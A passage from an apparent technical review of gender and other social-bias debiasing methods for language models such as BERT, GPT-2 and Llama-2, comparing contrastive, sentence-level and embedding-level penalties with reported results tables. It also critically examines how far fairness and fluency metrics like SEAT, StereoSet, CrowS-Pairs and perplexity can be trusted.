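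FairFil has a further difficulty because its *g* is a small trained network. Every male sentence is paired with a female copy and vice versa, so *g* could learn to match sentences of opposite gender. Keeping gender in the vectors would then help it rule out wrong matches. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the contrastive loss can leave bias behind, so they add a second term. Another small network predicts the embedding of the sentence's gendered word from the sentence vector, and the penalty is how much better it predicts that word than the gendered words of other sentences.

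All these methods also depend on the quality of the swapped copies, and swapping words mechanically can produce unnatural sentences. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) uses a larger model to write more natural counterfactuals and discards those that are most ambiguous for the smaller target model. The method trains the target model directly on the new text, without a penalty term, and preserves language modelling better than plain word-swapping does.

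Some pairs shouldn't match, such as medical questions whose answers depend on sex. For their reinforcement-learning experiments, Demir and colleagues labelled about 2,500 pairs of prompts by whether the demographic detail should affect the answer. FairFil, by contrast, treats every swap as irrelevant to meaning.

### FairFil's results

FairFil leaves BERT frozen and passes its sentence vector through a single-layer filter. Cheng and colleagues trained the filter on 183,060 sentences from the five sources that Liang and colleagues used for Sent-Debias. The table gives the average absolute SEAT effect size, followed by accuracy where there is a task.

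| BERT version | No debiasing | Sent-Debias | FairFil, contrastive loss only | FairFil, both terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 0.354 | 0.256 | 0.179 | 0.150 |
| Fine-tuned for sentiment | 0.291 / 92.7 | 0.212 / 89.1 | 0.191 / 91.7 | 0.182 / 91.6 |
| Fine-tuned for grammaticality | 0.181 / 57.6 | 0.217 / 55.4 | 0.141 / 56.5 | 0.120 / 56.5 |
| Fine-tuned for matching questions and answers | 0.365 / 91.3 | 0.321 / 90.6 | 0.266 / 91.0 | 0.222 / 90.8 |

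FairFil has the lowest average effect size in every row and loses less accuracy than Sent-Debias, but its results vary a lot between tests. In the sentiment model, the whole improvement comes from one of the six tests, which pairs names with mathematics and the arts. The effect size on that test fell from 1.153 to 0.099, while the average across the other five rose from 0.118 to 0.198.

Accuracy on these tasks is a poor measure of fluency. *MABEL* provided a more relevant one by testing FairFil on StereoSet's gender items, where its language-modelling score was 44.9, compared with 84.2 for the original BERT and 50 for random guessing. FairFil's stereotype score of 50.9 is close to the ideal of 50, but this is weak evidence of reduced bias because a model that can't tell meaningful words from meaningless ones would also score about 50.

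*MABEL* attributes the failure to training the filter without BERT's word-prediction layer, which therefore can't use the vectors it receives. This makes FairFil unsuitable for predicting text, but it isn't evidence that contrastive training harms fluency in general.

### Whether SEAT favours sentence-level methods

Cheng and colleagues also compared FairFil with word-level debiasing, which did worst, and they conclude that word-level methods can't reduce bias in sentences.

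Their word-level scores match Liang and colleagues' to three decimal places, so they are probably the same results and not a second test. If so, they have the same flaw, which is that they use a different kind of sentence vector from the scores for the other methods.

FairFil also has a more direct advantage on SEAT. The test compares short sentences built around male and female words or names, using the same vector that the filter modifies, and the filter's training pairs differ only in gendered words.

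Tests of other behaviour rank the methods differently. *Collapsed Language Models Promote Fairness* includes results for FairFil, Sent-Debias and Kaneko and Bollegala's target-word penalty on three such tests. The first measures how much better the model identifies which person a pronoun refers to when the answer fits a stereotype. The second compares how accurately it identifies men's and women's occupations from their biographies. The third is the inference test with neutral pairs such as an accountant and a man eating a bagel.

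| BERT version | Pronoun gap, harder sentences | Pronoun gap, easier sentences | Biography gap, overall | Biography gap, by occupation | Net neutral (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.8 | 12.5 | 1.19 | 0.144 | 79.9 |
| Sent-Debias | 31.0 | 11.4 | 1.18 | 0.144 | 79.3 |
| FairFil | 32.4 | 14.0 | 0.75 | 0.142 | 82.9 |
| Target-word penalty | 26.1 | 9.6 | 0.93 | 0.137 | 85.8 |

Lower is better for the gaps, and higher is better for net neutral. The target-word penalty does best on four of the five measures. FairFil does best only on biographies, which the model classifies as whole texts. On pronouns, which require information about individual words, FairFil barely helps with the harder sentences and makes results worse on the easier ones.

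The choice of test and baseline explains much of the word-level method's poor result in Cheng and colleagues' comparison. Sentence-level methods don't always do better on SEAT. In Kaneko and Bollegala's experiment, penalising one word usually lowered SEAT scores more than penalising every word. Methods that train the same pooled vector that SEAT measures seem to have the advantage.

### Adding word prediction to the loss

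*MABEL* avoids FairFil's main problem by training the whole of BERT and including masked-word prediction in the loss. Its training data consist of sentence pairs in which the first sentence (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), along with gender-swapped copies of both. The total is

loss = 0.95 × contrastive loss + 0.05 × alignment loss + 0.1 × masked-word loss

The contrastive loss pulls each premise towards its own hypothesis and away from the other hypotheses in the batch. In the published formula, these include the gender-swapped version of its own hypothesis, so the loss pushes a premise about a man playing football away from the hypothesis that a woman is playing. This makes sense for inference, since the premise doesn't imply that hypothesis, but it rewards the model for keeping gender in its vectors.

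The alignment loss trains the model to treat the genders alike. It is the squared difference between two cosine similarities, one for the original sentence pair and one for the gender-swapped pair. If the similarity between "A man in a white coat" and "A man is a doctor" is 0.8, and the similarity between the female versions is 0.6, the loss is 0.04. The loss is zero when the two similarities are equal, even if the male and female sentences have very different vectors. The model can therefore keep the gender information it needs to resolve pronouns.

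On StereoSet's gender items, *MABEL* lowered BERT's stereotype score from 60.3 to 56.9 and raised its language-modelling score from 84.2 to 84.8. It cut the pronoun gap to 23.7 on the harder sentences and 3.4 on the easier ones, better than any method in the table above. The comparison with FairFil doesn't isolate the effect of the masked-word loss, because *MABEL* also uses different data and trains the whole encoder. But *MABEL*'s results show that a loss on sentence vectors can reduce stereotyping without lowering the language-modelling score.

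### Pulling pairs together without pushing others apart

*Debiasing Sentence Embedders through Contrastive Word Pairs* (Kenneweg, Schröder and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler loss, the straight-line distance between the vectors of a sentence and its swapped copy. Despite the word "contrastive" in the title, the loss does not push unrelated sentences apart. Kenneweg and colleagues warn that a network could minimise this loss by shrinking every vector or giving every input the same vector, and they rely on a second training task to prevent this.

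They tested the loss on BERT with 20,000 news sentences that contain words from 11 gendered pairs. In one version, they alternated debiasing with masked-word prediction for 400,000 steps. In another, they alternated it with fine-tuning for a classification task, and in a third they did both.

Instead of using SEAT, they measured how much gender bias another network could recover from the debiased vectors. They trained a probe on the vectors of neutral sentences containing occupations to predict people's ratings of how stereotypically male or female each occupation is. A linear probe can use only information that lies along a direction. A nonlinear probe, with three hidden layers of 20 units, can also use nonlinear combinations of the coordinates.

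Kenneweg and colleagues report each probe's squared error, so a higher number means less bias. Always predicting the average rating gives an error of 0.0197. Dividing a probe's error by 0.0197 and subtracting the result from 1 gives approximately the share of the variation in ratings that the probe recovered. The shares shown here are for models without task fine-tuning.

| BERT version | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
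|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 91% |
| Sent-Debias | 77% | 90% |
| INLP | 20% | 89% |
| Pair-distance loss | 19% | 19% |

INLP hid the ratings from a linear probe but not from a nonlinear one. In a real system, the layers above the sentence vector are usually nonlinear too, so they could also recover the ratings. Sent-Debias made no difference to either probe. Only the pair-distance loss worked against both.

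Part of that success could be an artefact of smaller vectors. The loss measures straight-line distance, so halving every vector halves the loss. Kenneweg and colleagues trained each probe for at most 50 passes over the data at a fixed learning rate, and a probe learns more slowly from small inputs. Rescaling all the vectors to the same length before the test would show whether their size affected the result.

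After fine-tuning for grammaticality, with the loss applied in both stages, the linear probe recovered 44% and the nonlinear probe only 34%. A nonlinear probe should be able to do at least as well as a linear one, so its training must have missed some of the information. These percentages are therefore best read as lower bounds on the information that remains.

Adding the loss only during fine-tuning had little effect. The nonlinear probe recovered 80% of the variation in the grammaticality model and 85% in the sentiment model, compared with 84% and 87% without debiasing. Using the loss in both stages worked better. The probe then recovered 57% after sentiment training and almost nothing after training on question answering. Accuracy in that version was 1 to 2 points below the original BERT's on each of the three tasks.

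The debiasing loss acts on sentence vectors, and there is little evidence about how it affects fluency. Kenneweg and colleagues report that the masked-word loss stayed the same whether they debiased more or less often, but they don't give the numbers.

### FineDeb and the attempt to repair fluency

FineDeb, from Saravanan and colleagues, also has no term that pushes sentences apart, and it trains on language modelling only after debiasing. The debiasing phase fills templates from Reddit comments, such as "all … are criminals", with words for two genders, five racial groups or seven religions. Its loss acts on both words and sentences by matching the difference between two sentence vectors to the difference between the swapped words' hidden states. Saravanan and colleagues say the loss brings the target words' embeddings closer together, but it doesn't require that. Giving every sentence and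 every word the same vector would also satisfy it.

The second phase trains only the output layer, using news articles. This can adapt that layer to the altered hidden states but can't restore information they have lost. The table shows StereoSet's stereotype score, followed by its language-modelling score. The middle column gives results for a control that skipped the first phase.

| Type of bias | Original BERT | Output layer retrained only | FineDeb |
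|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 60.3 / 84.2 | 59.0 / 85.0 | 53.3 / 77.7 |
| Race | 57.0 / 84.2 | 56.4 / 83.8 | 50.8 / 75.4 |
| Religion | 59.7 / 84.2 | 61.5 / 83.1 | 50.4 / 74.1 |

The stereotype scores for race and religion are close to the ideal of 50, but the corresponding language-modelling scores fell by about 9 and 10 points, so some of the apparent fairness must come from worse predictions. If BERT had guessed at random on enough items to lower its language-modelling score to 74.1, its stereotype score for religion would have fallen to about 57. FineDeb's score is well below that, so most of the change is probably a real shift in preferences.

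Other tests gave mixed results. For gender, the average SEAT effect size fell from 0.62 to 0.36, and the CrowS-Pairs score moved closer to 50, from 57.3 to 54.6. For religion, the CrowS-Pairs score also ended closer to 50, going from 62.9 to 44.8, but the SEAT effect size rose from 0.49 to 0.67. For race, the SEAT effect size stayed at 0.62, and the CrowS-Pairs score moved further from 50, from 62.3 to 65.2. Saravanan and colleagues suggest that debiasing may have distorted the embeddings.

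They propose alternating the two phases in future work. Kenneweg and colleagues' results suggest this may help, since alternating steps let word prediction and debiasing adjust the same layers.

### Regularising gendered words towards neural collapse

*Collapsed Language Models Promote Fairness* (ICLR 2025) starts from a pattern called neural collapse. When a network trains on a classification task for a long time, the final-layer vectors of each class tend to cluster tightly around their mean. The class means spread out at equal angles, and each class's output weights line up with its mean.

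Predicting a word is a classification task in which every word in the vocabulary is a class. For a word such as "she", the class mean μ<sub>c</sub> is the average hidden state at positions where "she" is the right answer. The output weights *w*<sub>c</sub> are the word's row in the embedding table, which BERT also uses to score candidate words. The regulariser covers 425 gendered words:

penalty = standard deviation, across the words, of cosine similarity(*w*<sub>c</sub>, μ<sub>c</sub> − overall mean)

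If the similarity is 0.5 for "he" and 0.3 for "she", the standard deviation is 0.1. If both are 0.3, the penalty is zero. The penalty therefore encourages even alignment rather than strong alignment, and captures only one aspect of neural collapse. It is an embedding-level penalty because it uses individual words' hidden states and their rows in the table, not a sentence vector.

The formula never compares an occupation with a gender, so it's not obvious why it should reduce stereotyping. The argument for it is empirical. Three BERT models that other researchers had debiased in different ways all had more even alignment than the original. The paper adds the penalty to each of the three methods to test whether forcing the alignment improves fairness.

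| Method | StereoSet stereotype score | Language-modelling score |
|---|---|---|
| *MABEL* | 56.9 → 55.4 | 84.8 → 83.6 |
| ASE (two fairness penalties during fine-tuning) | 57.3 → 56.4 | 83.8 → 84.1 |
| BEC (fine-tuning on gender-swapped text) | 58.3 → 57.9 | 86.0 → 86.0 |

The improvements are small, and strengthening the penalty doesn't reliably increase them. With BEC, the strongest penalty tested gave a stereotype score of 58.9, which is worse than the score without a penalty.

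On the harder pronoun sentences, *MABEL*'s gap fell from 23.7 to 16.9. More than half of that came from a lower score on sentences that fit a stereotype, down from 84.9 to 81.1. The rest came from a higher score on sentences that go against one, up from 61.2 to 64.2.

The penalty also helped without any other debiasing method. When BERT was fine-tuned only to predict masked pronouns, adding the penalty lowered the stereotype score from 58.7 to 57.2. It also raised the language-modelling score from about 73 to 75, as inferred from the published combined scores. Both language-modelling scores are well below the original BERT's 84, so the penalty recovered only a small part of what was lost in pronoun training. GLUE scores mostly changed little across the three methods, and the paper doesn't report perplexity.

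### Contrastive training in larger generators

Korkmaz, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Paying Alignment Tax with Contrastive Learning*, applied a contrastive loss to the text generators GPT-2, Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) and Llama-2-7B. They aimed to make summaries of Reddit posts less toxic and more accurate, which is a different goal from treating two groups alike. Each summary's positive partners are versions of it translated into another language and back, and its negatives include toxic rewrites and summaries with the wrong names or numbers. The method doesn't use gender-swapped copies.

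A small extra network transforms the hidden state of every token, then averages the results over the tokens that belong to named entities. The loss compares these averages. It has a weight of 4 and is used alongside an ordinary language-modelling loss with a weight of 1.

| Model | Toxicity, original | Toxicity, contrastive | Faithfulness, original | Faithfulness, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
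| GPT-2 | 0.048 | 0.041 | 0.118 | 0.136 |
| Phi-2 | 0.067 | 0.053 | 0.044 | 0.239 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.083 | 0.068 | 0.040 | 0.325 |

Faithfulness here is a classifier's estimate of how well a summary preserves the post's key information. Learning to summarise could account for much of the striking improvement in the larger models, because they trained on about 18,000 posts with summaries and the originals did not. The contrastive loss seems to matter in GPT-2, at least. With a weight of 1 instead of 4, GPT-2's faithfulness was 0.086 and its toxicity 0.050, both worse than in the original model. Training each model with a weight of zero would separate the effect of the contrastive loss from that of learning to summarise.

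Korkmaz and colleagues do not report perplexity. They counted repetitive, empty and incoherent outputs from earlier debiasing methods, but did not include their own method in that comparison. Sent-Debias for gender raised the share of GPT-2's outputs that were repetitive from 1.4% to 94.9%.

The reported correlation of −0.549 is between a model's size and how often debiasing made its performance worse, not between fairness and fluency. It is the average of three correlations, each based on only three models. Even the strongest, −0.995, would miss the usual threshold for statistical significance with so few models. The trend was also not steady, since Phi-2, the middle-sized model, deteriorated most often.

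### A 2026 method that matches predictions

*A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (August 2026) keeps the idea of paired sentences but applies the loss to the model's output. Its method, HEIMAT, builds groups of prompts that differ only in a demographic word, then penalises the divergence between each prompt's next-word probabilities and the group's average. It does not penalise hidden states or embeddings, so it is closer to Qian and colleagues' gender-equalizing loss than to FairFil.

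In BERT, HEIMAT lowered the StereoSet stereotype score for gender from 60.3 to 52.7, slightly better than FineDeb's 53.3. In Llama-2-7B, the score fell from 70.6 to 55.5. Average GLUE scores dropped by only 0.2 points in BERT and 0.3 in Llama-2, but the paper reports neither StereoSet's language-modelling score nor perplexity for the debiased models. The paper's only sample from the debiased Llama-2 begins awkwardly, with "On Sunday, this black man like has a serious accident", but the prompt already ended with "like".

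Training covered only gender and race, but other biases changed too. BERT's CrowS-Pairs score for religion fell from 71.4 to 43.8, past the ideal of 50, while its score for age rose from 55.2 to 63.2, further from the ideal.

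## How far the fairness and fluency scores can be trusted

In most of the experiments, embedding-level and sentence-level penalties scored similarly, so a modest flaw in a score could reverse their ranking. Perplexity can fail to reflect worse predictions near sensitive words, and a stereotype score can improve because the model has got worse.

### What average perplexity hides

If a penalty doubles perplexity from 18 to 36 on the 1% of tokens that follow a sensitive word, overall perplexity rises only from 18 to about 18.1 (18<sup>0.99</sup> × 36<sup>0.01</sup>). The extra training could cancel even that rise by lowering perplexity on the other 99% of tokens from 18 to 17.87, which would bring overall perplexity back to 18.0.

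The subset perplexity that Huang and colleagues report is also diluted, because it covers whole articles. In a 500-word article that mentions a baker five times, only five words, again 1%, come straight after "baker", so the subset figure would also be 18.1. If one article in ten mentions an occupation, the figure for the full test set would be 18.01. The subset figure is therefore more sensitive than the full-set figure, but still not sensitive enough.

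In the news model, subset perplexity for countries rose from 18.7 to at most 18.9. This could mean that perplexity rose by about 1% on every token, or that it nearly tripled on one token in a hundred and stayed the same on the rest.

Perplexity is measured on human-written text, so a model that ignores "baker" can soon work out the subject from words like "flour" and "oven". When the model generates text, it reads only its own words and may never get back to baking. This could be why relevance fell so far in Huang and colleagues' models while perplexity hardly moved. Reporting the loss separately for the first ten or so tokens after each sensitive word would be a more direct test.

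### How a damaged model can look fair

Meade and colleagues point out that a debiased model may improve its StereoSet stereotype score just by becoming a worse language model, because a model that guesses at random gets the ideal score of 50.

A rough calculation can show how much of an improvement this might explain. Suppose the damage makes a model answer a share *r* of the items at random and leaves its other answers unchanged. Both the stereotype score and the language-modelling score then move towards 50 by the same proportion:

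new score = 50 + (1 − *r*) × (old score − 50)

The fall in the language-modelling score gives *r*, and the formula then predicts the stereotype score of a model that is damaged but no less biased.

In Meade and colleagues' results for ALBERT, further training on gender-swapped text cut the language-modelling score from 89.8 to 77.1, which makes *r* 32%. That alone would lower the stereotype score from 59.9 to 56.8. The actual score was 55.9, so random answers could account for about three quarters of the improvement. Further training with more dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) cut the language-modelling score by the same amount, but the stereotype score fell only to 58.4, a smaller drop than random answers alone would produce. For Sent-Debias in GPT-2, the formula accounts for only about 1 point of a 6.6-point improvement.

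A model that has lost information may favour whichever word is more common rather than guess at random, and this could move its stereotype score in either direction.

Small test sets make the scores noisy. CrowS-Pairs has only 105 items about religion, so each one can change the score by almost a point. Sent-Debias moved GPT-2's score on these items from 62.9 to 35.2, and Meade and colleagues suspect that such swings come from the small size of the test set. They also warn that a score of 50 doesn't show that a model is unbiased. A model could get that score by strongly preferring the stereotype on half the items and its opposite on the rest.

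Scores based on generated text are open to the same objection, since a model that ignores the occupation in the prompt also looks fair.

### Why a low SEAT score is weak evidence

May and colleagues say that SEAT can detect the presence of bias but not its absence. A small effect does not rule out a larger one with other words, other sentences or another choice of sentence vector.

Some of their own results made May and colleagues doubt the test. SEAT-7 (mathematics versus the arts) and SEAT-8 (science versus the arts) use word sets of the same size and cover much the same stereotype, so their p-values should be similar. Instead, they were 0.00001 and 0.14 for BERT, and 0.89 and 0.0001 for GPT, the predecessor of GPT-2. May and colleagues suggest that the templates may carry more meaning than intended, or that cosine similarity may be a poor measure of how alike two sentences are to these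 models.

Meade and colleagues doubt SEAT because it found no significant gender bias in GPT-2, which preferred the stereotype on 62.7% of StereoSet's gender items. The failure is specific to gender, since GPT-2 showed significant effects on five of their seven race tests and one of their four religion tests.

SEAT's template sentences and pooled vectors probably explain part of the failure. *Mind Your Bias* (2022) compares several association tests on five models. Sentence-level SEAT gave the fewest significant results for GPT-2, but a related test called CEAT gave significant results for GPT-2 every time. CEAT uses the vectors of individual words in many natural sentences, so it avoids the templates and the pooling. It also draws on far more samples, which can make even a small association significant.

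All this weakens Kaneko and Bollegala's case for penalising one word instead of every word in the sentence, because their bias scores for that comparison come from SEAT alone.

### Bias that survives a projection

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) raised a more basic objection to measuring bias along a gender direction. Removing the gender component from "nurse" and "receptionist" leaves neither word closer to "she" than to "he". But the two words stay close to each other and to other words that people associate with women, so their positions still reflect the stereotype.

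Gonen and Goldberg tested two sets of debiased word vectors. One came from the 2016 projection procedure. The other was a version of GloVe trained with a modified loss that pushes gender information into a single coordinate, which users can then drop. The researchers took the 500 most male and 500 most female words by their original bias, leaving out words such as "mother", and had an algorithm sort them into two clusters without telling it their gender. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others.

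| Test | Projection: before | Projection: after | Ordinary GloVe | Modified GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words whose cluster matches their original gender bias | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy on new words | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Correlation between a profession's original bias and its number of male-biased neighbours | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Guessing would give 50% in the first two rows, so most of the grouping survived both methods.

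Some of what survived debiasing is ordinary meaning. The clusters included "rookie" and "teammates" on the male side and "sew" and "watercolors" on the female side, and a classifier could separate sport from crafts without using gender. Removing that difference would make the words unusable. Gonen and Goldberg worry that a program screening job applications could learn to score one such group of words above the other, and so favour men without using an explicitly gendered word.

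The objection applies most directly to Bordia and Bowman's penalty on the embedding table, which shrinks the same component whose removal Gonen and Goldberg showed to be insufficient. Qian and colleagues made this point when they proposed a loss on the output instead. Applying the penalty during training does not avoid the objection, because the modified GloVe vectors also came from a training loss. The objection also applies to the chatbot penalty that pulled "he" and "she" together, since it does not directly affect the distance between "nurse" and "receptionist".

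The same criticism probably applies to Kaneko and Bollegala's penalty, in both its word-level and sentence-level forms, because it makes hidden states perpendicular to the vectors of gendered words but doesn't compare stereotyped words with each other. This is an inference, since Gonen and Goldberg tested only fixed word vectors. Kenneweg and colleagues provide direct evidence for sentence vectors. Their nonlinear probe recovered nearly as much information from BERT after Sent-Debias or INLP as before.

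The objection applies less to Huang and colleagues' embedding regularisation, which compares whole hidden states and doesn't depend on a chosen direction. It applies more to sentiment regularisation, because another classifier might still detect sentiment differences that the classifier used in the penalty misses.

For a text generator, recoverable information matters only if it affects the text. Huang and colleagues scored the text itself, so any remaining information that changed its sentiment would have worsened the fairness scores for both the embedding-level and sentence-level penalties.

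### Sentiment classifiers as trainers and judges

Google's sentiment service supplied the labels for sentiment regularisation and also scored the results, so the evaluation could miss the service's own biases. If the service scored any text that mentions Libya 0.1 too low, training that fully equalised its scores would make the actual sentiment of the text about Libya 0.1 more positive than that of the text about Iceland, even though the measured gap would be zero.

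A second classifier can reveal this error only if it doesn't make the same one. Huang and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Kiritchenko and Mohammad that found systematic race and gender bias across more than 200 sentiment systems. Their BERT classifier is a separate model, but it was also trained on human writing and could give the same countries unfairly low scores.

Names don't affect the count of opinion words, but the count would treat "not good" as positive. Replacing each sensitive word with a neutral placeholder before scoring would also keep names from affecting a stronger classifier's scores.

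The human ratings are the best check on the classifiers, though they covered only two pairs of words. Huang and colleagues report a strong correlation between the automatic scores and human judgements.

The service's scores can still favour sentence-level regularisation, because only that penalty uses the service's labels and can gain by fitting their quirks. The word count is a fairer comparison, and neither penalty did better on it overall.

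### Two tests of the same stereotypes

Bias tests usually differ in both content and method, which makes disagreements between them hard to interpret. Felkner, Lim and May (2025) kept the content the same in *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics*. They took the stereotypes in WinoQueer, which LGBTQ+ people reported in a survey, and measured each one in two ways.

The token-probability score is the percentage of sentence pairs in which the model assigns the stereotype a higher probability when it is about the minority group than when it is about the majority group. For the entailment score, the researchers fine-tuned each model to predict whether one sentence implies another, then gave it premises such as "Riley is nonbinary" and "Riley is cisgender", each with the conclusion "Riley is just confused". The main entailment score is the percentage of cases in which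 the model gives the conclusion a higher probability after the minority premise than after the majority premise. Ideally, both scores are 50.

The nine models, all versions of BERT, RoBERTa or GPT-2, had between 109 million and 1.61 billion parameters. Each also had two debiased versions, one trained further on news about the community and the other on tweets from it.

| Model and debiasing text | Token probability: before → after | Entailment: before → after |
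|---|---|---|
| BERT base uncased, news | 74.5 → 45.7 | 62.5 → 51.3 |
| BERT large cased, news | 70.7 → 58.5 | 63.2 → 79.5 |
| RoBERTa base, tweets | 69.2 → 54.3 | 73.5 → 77.7 |
| GPT-2 medium, tweets | 55.8 → 38.7 | 59.9 → 72.4 |

The token-probability score fell in all 18 debiased versions, while the entailment score rose in eight of them. After training on news, BERT large cased looks much less biased by token probability but much more biased by entailment.

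Felkner and colleagues don't conclude that entailment is the better measure. They tried eight ways of turning the entailment probabilities into a score, and only five of the 28 pairs of resulting scores had an *R*² above 0.5. *R*² is the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line fit to the other explains. The *R*² between token probability and any version of the entailment score never exceeded 0.33. Both measures were also sensitive to wording, such as whether the majority premise used "cis" or "straight".

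Some models may also have relearned stereotypes during fine-tuning, since each learned the entailment task from about 400,000 examples, in a single run, after debiasing. The disagreement could then reflect a real change in the model as well as a difference between the tests. The debiasing used new training text rather than a penalty, but the same uncertainty applies to any penalty that developers judge by one kind of score.

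### Whether scores on vectors predict generated text

Researchers who study generated text often leave out embedding-based scores. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) does so on the grounds that bias in embeddings does not always carry over into generated text, citing the survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*.

The strongest correlations in recent work involve probabilities rather than vectors. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) measured how much more often four models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, link a pronoun to each of 40 occupations when the pronoun is male. They calculated this once from token probabilities and once from answers to a multiple-choice prompt, and the two sets of results had correlations of at least 0.94. Using the same measure both times probably raised the correlations, and a high correlation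 gives little information about the amount of bias. In the largest Llama model, average bias fell from 22.0% to 9.9% under prompting, although the same occupations still leaned towards the same gender.

In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) changed the model rather than only measuring correlations. Their loss includes the squared difference between the probabilities the model gives "women" and "men" as answers to questions such as who often has difficulty repaying a loan. When that gap shrank, decisions on credit, employment and income data were also fairer in most of their settings. They measured fairness in classification, so the result may not hold for open-ended text.

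Evidence on vectors is less consistent. In *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets*, Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025) scored bias by whether a concept such as "doctor" lies closer to "male" or to "female" inside the model. They compared this score with several measures of behaviour, including two labelled I.F. and G.F., which are Huang and colleagues' abbreviations for individual and group fairness.

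| Model | Correlation with I.F. | Correlation with G.F. |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | −0.71 | 1.00 |

For Llama, the vector score correlated perfectly (1.00) with one fairness measure and negatively with the other. All six reported correlations are values that a rank correlation over six items can take. If six items were compared, only the 1.00 would be statistically significant.

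A larger test gives more support to vector scores. In *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Mistral, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on harmful and harmless data. They then blended the resulting models to get seven versions of each, from safe to harmful. They described every sentence by its cosine similarities to 1,000 fixed reference sentences, which makes different versions of a model easier to compare. Their score measures how far sentences about a group moved towards negative sentences, relative to the original model.

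This shift correlated significantly with the change in the bias or toxicity of the models' output in 15 of 18 settings, with a strength of up to 0.84. The correlation was weak in every setting for Gemma. The tests also somewhat overstate significance, because they treat results for different groups in the same model as independent observations. A version of SEAT was worse than the new score at identifying the more biased models on two of the three benchmarks.

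These models differ in bias because of their training data, and none was trained to improve the score. A penalty on hidden states does train a model to improve this kind of score. Jeliński and colleagues warn that a model trained to keep their measure small won't necessarily produce less biased text. Their correlations therefore can't show that a penalty that lowers SEAT scores, such as Kaneko and Bollegala's, would make generated text fairer.
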